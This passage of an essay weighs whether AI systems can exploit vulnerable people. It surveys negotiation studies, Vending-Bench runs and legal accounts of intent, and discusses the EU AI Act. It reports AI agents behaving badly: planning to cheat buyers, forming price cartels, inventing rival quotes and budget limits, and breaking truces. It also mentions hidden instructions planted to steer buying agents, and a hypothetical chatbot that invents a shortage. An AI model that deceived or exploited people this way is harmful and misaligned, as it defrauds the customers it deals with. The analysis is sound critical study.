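The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on average. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic also couldn't show that Opus was more likely to sell a given item, or that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made any difference.

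Some employees asked their agents to lowball people, but Anthropic didn't tell Opus to take advantage of Haiku. Opus may have just bargained better with everyone. For instance, it first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, while Haiku asked $40. The participants were volunteers from one company selling things they could do without, so the results show little about what would happen to a seller who was short of money.

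Stronger models don't always bargain better. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models in one family bargained better than smaller ones, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and success across the models it tested. All of those models did worse as buyers when the seller had a monopoly, much like the shoppers in Southside. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which studied contracts between firms, found that more capable models realise more of the possible gains and are better at refusing deals that would leave them worse off.

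### Having the information and failing to use it

The shop's software gained from the shoppers' situation without any information about it, whereas some bargaining models have had such information and gained nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model called Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car by settling ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. A clever seller would give way on the terms the buyer cared about and demand something valuable in return.

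The sellers identified the buyers' priorities correctly and early. But the buyers did better and the sellers did worse than in trials where neither side had such a list, because the sellers often gave the buyers what they wanted. The final deal depended more on the first price anyone mentioned than on what either side valued. Making the agents write down a trade before each offer didn't make the agreements more efficient. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 makes it somewhat less likely that these results are a quirk of one model. Still, a list of priorities isn't quite a weakness, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to bargain.

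*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on a buying agent that did have such training, through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and adjusts towards whatever scores well. The researchers then tested the buyer against simulated sellers that acted desperate and begged for a higher price, or used insults and threats. Untrained models tended to give way, but the trained buyer kept its gains. Against insulting sellers, it got more than three times as much as the best reasoning models in the comparison.

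The paper describes this as robustness against manipulation. That is reasonable for the test, since the begging sellers were programs that didn't need money. But a buyer that has learned to ignore begging will presumably also ignore a person who really needs the money. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the buyer would single her out by offering her less than it offers anyone else.

Training can also make an agent easier to take advantage of. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a bargaining model less selective about the deals it accepted. The researchers attribute this to the scoring, which gave zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a losing deal. Agreeing to a bad deal therefore didn't lower the model's score, and the other party could gain from that.

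Buying agents have other weaknesses that a seller could use. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers mostly at Microsoft, in which customers' agents order from restaurants and hire contractors. The researchers themselves wrote deceptive descriptions for some businesses, with fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals, or hidden instructions to the buying agent. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B often sent their customers' money to these businesses, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

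Every model, including Sonnet 4.5, strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. A business that replied quickly was 10 to 30 times as likely to be chosen as one that replied late. Bansal and colleagues point out that businesses would then gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell.

The businesses in this market didn't learn from experience, so there is no evidence here that they would find the bias themselves. But software could find it without any information about how buying agents compare offers. If it varied its reply time and counted the resulting orders, it would soon settle on the fastest reply, just as the shop's software settled on $40.

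### Agents that plan to cheat

In other experiments, the software describes the weak point explicitly. Repairs and medical treatment are standard examples of markets where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such a market with language models as both buyers and sellers. Even when the researchers gave the sellers no objective, the sellers planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge the high price.

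The sellers often gained nothing from this, because most of the buying agents stayed away. A rule that made sellers liable for inadequate treatment brought the buyers back and ended the inadequate treatment. But sellers that weren't instructed to care about others still overcharged when they could.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) looked at sellers in a simulated online market whose only safeguard was a rating system. No seller was told to cheat, but all of them planned to at the end of the game, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. About 63% planned to come back under a new identity, and 23% and 16% planned to use two other loopholes. These figures describe plans, not money taken from buyers.

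Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model manages a vending-machine business. According to TechFeed, the second version gives each model $500 and a simulated year, and scores it only on its final bank balance. The models have no training in this particular business, and their competitors, customers and suppliers are either simulated or other models.

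In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price cartel in the simulation and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to competitors desperate for stock, Futurism reported. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* says that of these tactics, only the price-fixing remained in its successor, Opus 4.8, and that there was less of it. Models with the same goal can therefore behave quite differently, so the goal can't be the whole explanation.

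Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to the earlier tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes the model's plan to profit from supplying a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Fable 5 described the dependence it meant to create and what it would gain from it, whereas the chatbot that encouraged people who liked red had no comparable description of what made them susceptible. Here too, though, the written reasoning may not show what produced the behaviour.

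In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 in a version of the simulation called the Arena, where the models can trade with each other. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up rival quotes when negotiating with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds. Opus 5 also broke 11 truces with other models, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi.

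It is less clear who gained from this. Opus 5 broke the most truces but finished a round that month with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Many of the truces were agreements to keep prices up, so the simulated customers may have been better off when Opus 5 broke them.

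## Can an AI system exploit someone without intending to?

The shop's pricing software charges Southside residents $40 for a filter that costs $20 elsewhere, because they have no other place to buy one. On some accounts, a landlord who overcharged his tenants for the same reason, without noticing, would be exploiting them. It is harder to say that software exploits anyone, mainly because exploiters usually intend something and gain something, and software may do neither.

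As a second case, suppose a heating firm uses a language-model chatbot to negotiate prices with customers and instructs it only to get the best price it can. Replacing a boiler costs the firm $1,800, and most customers pay about $2,400. One January, a woman mentions that her heating has failed and that she has a newborn baby. The chatbot falsely replies that only one engineer is free that week, and she agrees to pay $3,100. The pricing software has only sales figures to go on, but here the conversation reveals the customer's vulnerability.

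### What software can intend

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention in a way that can apply to software. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been certain anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants and intends them to grow, because if they were certain to grow without water, she would have no reason to water them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

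In symbols, let U(a) be the score an agent expects from its action a. Let U(a′ | o) be the score it would expect from another action, a′, if the outcome o still happened just as it does under a. The agent intends o if, for some a′,

U(a) ≤ U(a′ | o)

and no smaller part of o would be enough. The last condition keeps out side effects. It also allows for reasons that work only together, as when someone gives to charity partly to help, partly to look good and partly for the tax deduction, and wouldn't give for any one of these alone.

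In Southside, the software earns $36 per visitor at a price of $40 and $19 at a price of $20. If residents were going to hand over the $36 anyway, the software would have no reason to charge $40 rather than $20, so it intends to get the money. At $40, about 50 more visitors in every 1,000 leave without a filter. If those 50 were going to leave without one anyway, a price of $20 would earn only $18 per visitor. The software would still charge $40, so their leaving without a filter is a side effect.

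The software doesn't intend the residents to lack alternatives either, because it can't affect that. Ward and colleagues make a similar point about a system that recommends videos and scores higher the longer people watch. Some users fall asleep with the app running, which raises the system's score, but the system can't make them fall asleep and so doesn't intend them to.

Human exploiters may not intend the weakness they use either. The man at the edge of the pit intends to get a million euros, but he doesn't intend the other man to be in the pit. An exploiter usually finds a weakness rather than causing it, so we can't use a definition of intended outcomes to determine whether he is using it. We can determine this with the test of responsiveness, which the pricing software meets.

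An agent's intentions also depend on how it represents the world. In one of the paper's examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but didn't intend this death. Likewise, the pricing software intends to get money from people who are trapped, but it doesn't intend to get it from them *as* trapped people, because it has no variable for being trapped.

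### Testing for intention

Researchers have difficulty finding out what a machine-learning system represents. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a test based only on behaviour, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system then acts differently. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the first definition if the system acts optimally in all circumstances and changes its behaviour only when doing so earns more.

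In one example, a program had learned to play a video game with a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, the program carried on to the end of the level, so it hadn't been trying to get the coin. In another, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making a user say "banana". It dropped hints until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting.

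We could test the heating chatbot in the same way by replaying the conversation with a customer who agrees to $3,100 at the start. If the chatbot no longer mentions a shortage of engineers, that is evidence that it made up the shortage to get the money.

This evidence may be misleading, however. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. On its face, the test seems to show that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may instead have revealed what the instructions were for, or changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. These explanations are hard to rule out because it is difficult to change only one thing at a time in a conversation.

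They also accept that a very broad range of systems may have intentions by this test. A thermostat seems to pass it, since it would leave the heating off if the room were certain to be warm anyway. Nobody would blame a thermostat for anything, so a system can have intentions in this sense without being able to wrong anyone. Ferguson's definition of exploitation depends on belief or negligence rather than intent, and the test provides no evidence of either.

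*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and have no agency in any meaningful sense. But a salesman gets his targets from his employer and can still intend to meet them. The paper's better argument is that calling these systems agents draws attention away from the organisations that build and use them.

### Judging AI without asking what it intended

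*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024) centers on that worry. Many laws apply only to people who acted with a certain intention. If AI programs have no intentions, a firm might escape these laws by having a program do the work. Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. They also propose holding the people who design and use the programs to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In general, they argue, replacing a human agent with a program should not reduce the care a firm owes its customers. The heating firm would therefore be as responsible for the invented shortage as if a salesman had invented it.

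The presumption covers cases that Ward and colleagues' definition leaves out. Under their definition, someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, because he would want the explosion whether or not they were going to die. Lawyers call such near-certain side effects indirectly intended. The 50 people who go home without a filter are a much milder example.

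Ayres and Balkin ignore actual intentions because, they argue, the law looks into people's minds mainly to protect their freedom. An American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. Without that rule, people might be afraid to criticise politicians. A program isn't afraid of being sued and has no freedom to protect. This argument is convincing about the program, but less so about the firm, which may give up a useful system if it has to pay for every harm. A standard of reasonable care partly answers this objection, because the firm pays only for harms it could reasonably have prevented.

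Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that lacking a mind doesn't prevent AI from having intentions, because courts have never treated a finding of intent as a description of what was in someone's mind. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke, and the court held him to the sale because he had seemed serious. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional by considering, among other things, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design invites trust, and whether it deals with vulnerable people.

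They also ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between AI agents. The agents claimed budget ceilings and cost constraints that weren't in their instructions. The evidence is modest because no people took part in the bargaining, and an AI program, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments with little human steering. Still, it suggests that the heating firm should expect false claims like the invented shortage. Gervais and Nay argue that a firm may be reckless if it knows about such behaviour and uses the system in a sensitive field without proper safeguards. A firm that refuses to test its system may be wilfully blind. Both ideas resemble Ferguson's clause about people who ought to have known.

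Ayres and Balkin disagree with Gervais and Nay less than it seems. Ayres and Balkin are willing to ascribe intentions to a program where the law requires intent, and Gervais and Nay don't want to blame or punish programs, but both pairs of lawyers would hold people and companies liable.

*Operational Agency* (2026) looks for intent in the goal that a system pursues, which it compares to a company's policy. A reward for copying the look of a competitor's products would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. If the heating firm had trained its chatbot to charge more when customers had no heating, the firm's intent to exploit them would be clear. But the firm asked only for the best price, as nearly every seller does, so we can infer little about its intent from the goal alone.

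### Who gains?

Even if the pricing software intends to get the money, it keeps none of the money. On Vrousalis's 2013 account, an exploiter's well-being has to rise, so software that has no well-being can't itself exploit anyone.

One could say instead that an agent benefits whenever it achieves its goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses the legal liability of AI agents, describes them as behaving in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, but does not claim that they get satisfaction from achieving their goals. If achieving a goal were enough to benefit, a chess program would benefit from winning. This sense of "benefit" is very thin and doesn't help explain why anyone would object to an exploiter's gains.

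A more natural view is that the shop exploits people *through* the software. Suppose a salesman on a fixed wage overcharges desperate customers. He may gain nothing, but his employer does, and we would say the firm exploits the customers through him. Unlike the software, the salesman may also be to blame.

A critic might compare the heating firm with the innocent son who received some of what his father had saved by underpaying a migrant worker, since nobody at the firm had heard of the woman with the baby. But the son had no part in how his father got the money. The firm's gain is much more than luck because the firm set up the chatbot to get money from customers and can change how it works.

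The requirement of well-being is also hard to apply to companies. A company has no feelings, so if it benefits from exploitation, either its owners are the ones who benefit or making a profit is enough. If making a profit is enough, an AI system that could own money might also benefit. Gervais and Nay note that several American states already let AI systems operate limited liability companies without continuous human oversight.

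Suppose such a company sells the filters. It spends all its profits on stock, and its owners have forgotten that it exists. Southside residents still pay $20 too much, but nobody's well-being goes up. Vrousalis would have to say that nobody exploits them, at least until an owner remembers the company. That is hard to accept, because the residents lose the same money and can't be expected to know where it ends up. It seems better to require only that the exploiter receive the gain. On that version, a company could be an exploiter, and so could an AI system that held property, but the shop's pricing software could not, because it owns nothing.

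### How the accounts judge the two companies

If we assume that both prices are unfair, the main accounts give these verdicts.

| Account | What it requires | Does the system meet it? | Does the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner | An earlier rights violation that gives one side more and the other less | No, since it owns nothing | Only with such a violation, for example if a factory illegally polluted Southside's water |
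| Ferguson (2020) | An unfair gain, and either a belief that it wrongs the other person or fault for not believing it | No, since it has no gain and probably no such belief | Yes, once it knows or ought to know |
| Responsiveness | Worse terms because of the other person's weakness, and a gain from them | Only partly, since the gain goes to the company | Yes, through the system |
| Vrousalis (2013) | Use of someone's vulnerability for a net benefit | No, if it has no well-being | Yes, if it can use a vulnerability through software |

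The two cases differ under Ferguson's later argument about consent. Southside residents know what they are buying and what it costs, so their consent may well be valid. The woman with the baby agreed because of a false statement, so her consent isn't valid, and the heating firm wrongs her even if it never meant to deceive anyone.

Vrousalis's test of respect, by contrast, is hard for both companies to pass, because they would have to justify their prices to their customers without reason for shame. Software can't have that conversation, but the shop's owner can. He might say that the computer sets the price, but if a resident asked why the price was $40, he would have to say it was because she had nowhere else to go.

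On Roemer's theory, whether Southside residents are exploited depends on what they and other people own, and the answer would be the same if a clerk set the price instead of software. Young would focus on what happens when thousands of shops use similar software. Residents of districts with few shops might then steadily pay more than others, although nobody had decided that they should. She would hold every firm that took part responsible for helping to change this, without necessarily blaming any of them.

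### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act prohibits some exploitation by AI systems, whether or not anyone intends it or gains from it. Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit someone's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". As the law firm Wiggin quotes it, the system must have "the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" a person's behaviour, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* stresses that because of the words "or the effect", a company can break the rule without intending to.

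The neighbouring ban on manipulation, in Article 5(1)(a), has the same wording about effects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers added the wording so that the ban would also cover systems not intended to change behaviour. Recital 29, in the Act's preamble, says that the firms involved need not intend the harm, although it makes some allowance for outside factors they couldn't reasonably foresee.

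Instead of intent and gain, the Act requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, and many standard cases of exploitation involve neither. The hiker who pays $1,000 for water makes a sensible choice and is better off. Each buyer in Southside loses only $20 and gets a filter she wanted, so Article 5(1)(b) probably doesn't apply to the shop.

The heating chatbot's false statement is a clearer case of distorting someone's behaviour. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", and an invented shortage probably does. The harder questions are whether losing $700 is significant harm and whether having a newborn in a cold house counts as a social or economic situation. According to DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines define vulnerabilities broadly, to include emotional and other susceptibility,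 but the Act still requires the vulnerability to come from one of the listed sources.

The ban can cover prices. Freshfields reports that the guidelines give the example of insurance pricing that exploits people's economic situation to charge poorer customers more. If Southside were poor and the software set the price of health insurance, residents might go without treatment, and the harm would be much easier to show. The chatbot that learned to encourage gamblers also seems closer to what lawmakers had in mind than the filter shop.

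A 2026 amendment to the Act, which took effect on 27 July, added two practices to the eight that Article 5 already prohibited and rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the new practices as sexual deepfakes made without consent and child sexual abuse material. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

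### Rules about motives, responses and results

A rule against bad motives, such as "never try to take advantage of a customer", would not be enough to keep a company's systems from exploiting people. The pricing software would satisfy this rule and still charge Southside $40. The company could check a chatbot for bad motives by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers, but the experiment with simulated gamblers showed that this reasoning can make harmful advice look well meant.

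A rule about responses would forbid worse terms for people who have no alternatives. The heating firm could test its chatbot by running 200 conversations that are identical except that the customer mentions a newborn in half of them. If the average price is $2,900 with the baby and $2,400 without, the chatbot is charging more for the customer's need. The firm should subtract any real extra cost, such as $150 for an urgent visit, leaving $350 unexplained.

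This check doesn't require a theory of what the chatbot believes or intends. But the testers have to think of the right weaknesses, and a system may respond to something that is only correlated with a weakness, as the trained chatbot did with users' favourite colours. The rule also allows charging everyone a high price, which would leave Southside no better off.

A limit on results would prevent that. The shop could refuse to sell any filter for more than, say, 30% above its cost. This rule is easy to check and covers weaknesses that nobody has thought of. But someone has to decide what margin is fair, and a strict limit may stop the shop from serving places where it sells too little to cover its other expenses.

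*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would presumably not invent a shortage of engineers, because that is a false statement made to get money. But it could still charge $40 for a filter if no law forbids the shop to do so.

The heating firm could therefore rely mostly on test conversations, since it can leave the baby out of the story and see whether the price changes. The shop can't open a rival store in Southside just to see whether its software would charge less, so it would do better to limit its margin.
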